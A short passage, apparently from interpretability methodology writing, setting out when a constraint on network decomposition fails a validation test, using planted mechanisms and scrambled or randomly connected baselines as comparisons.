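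A constraint fails the test if its target metric improves at equal fidelity while predictions, edits and recovery of planted mechanisms stay the same or get worse. It also fails if scrambled components, or components with randomly placed connections, do as well on those measures. If the constraint improves recovery of planted mechanisms that have the form it assumes but worsens recovery of the rest, it can still be useful for finding mechanisms of that form, but its components aren't evidence that the network mostly consists of such mechanisms.
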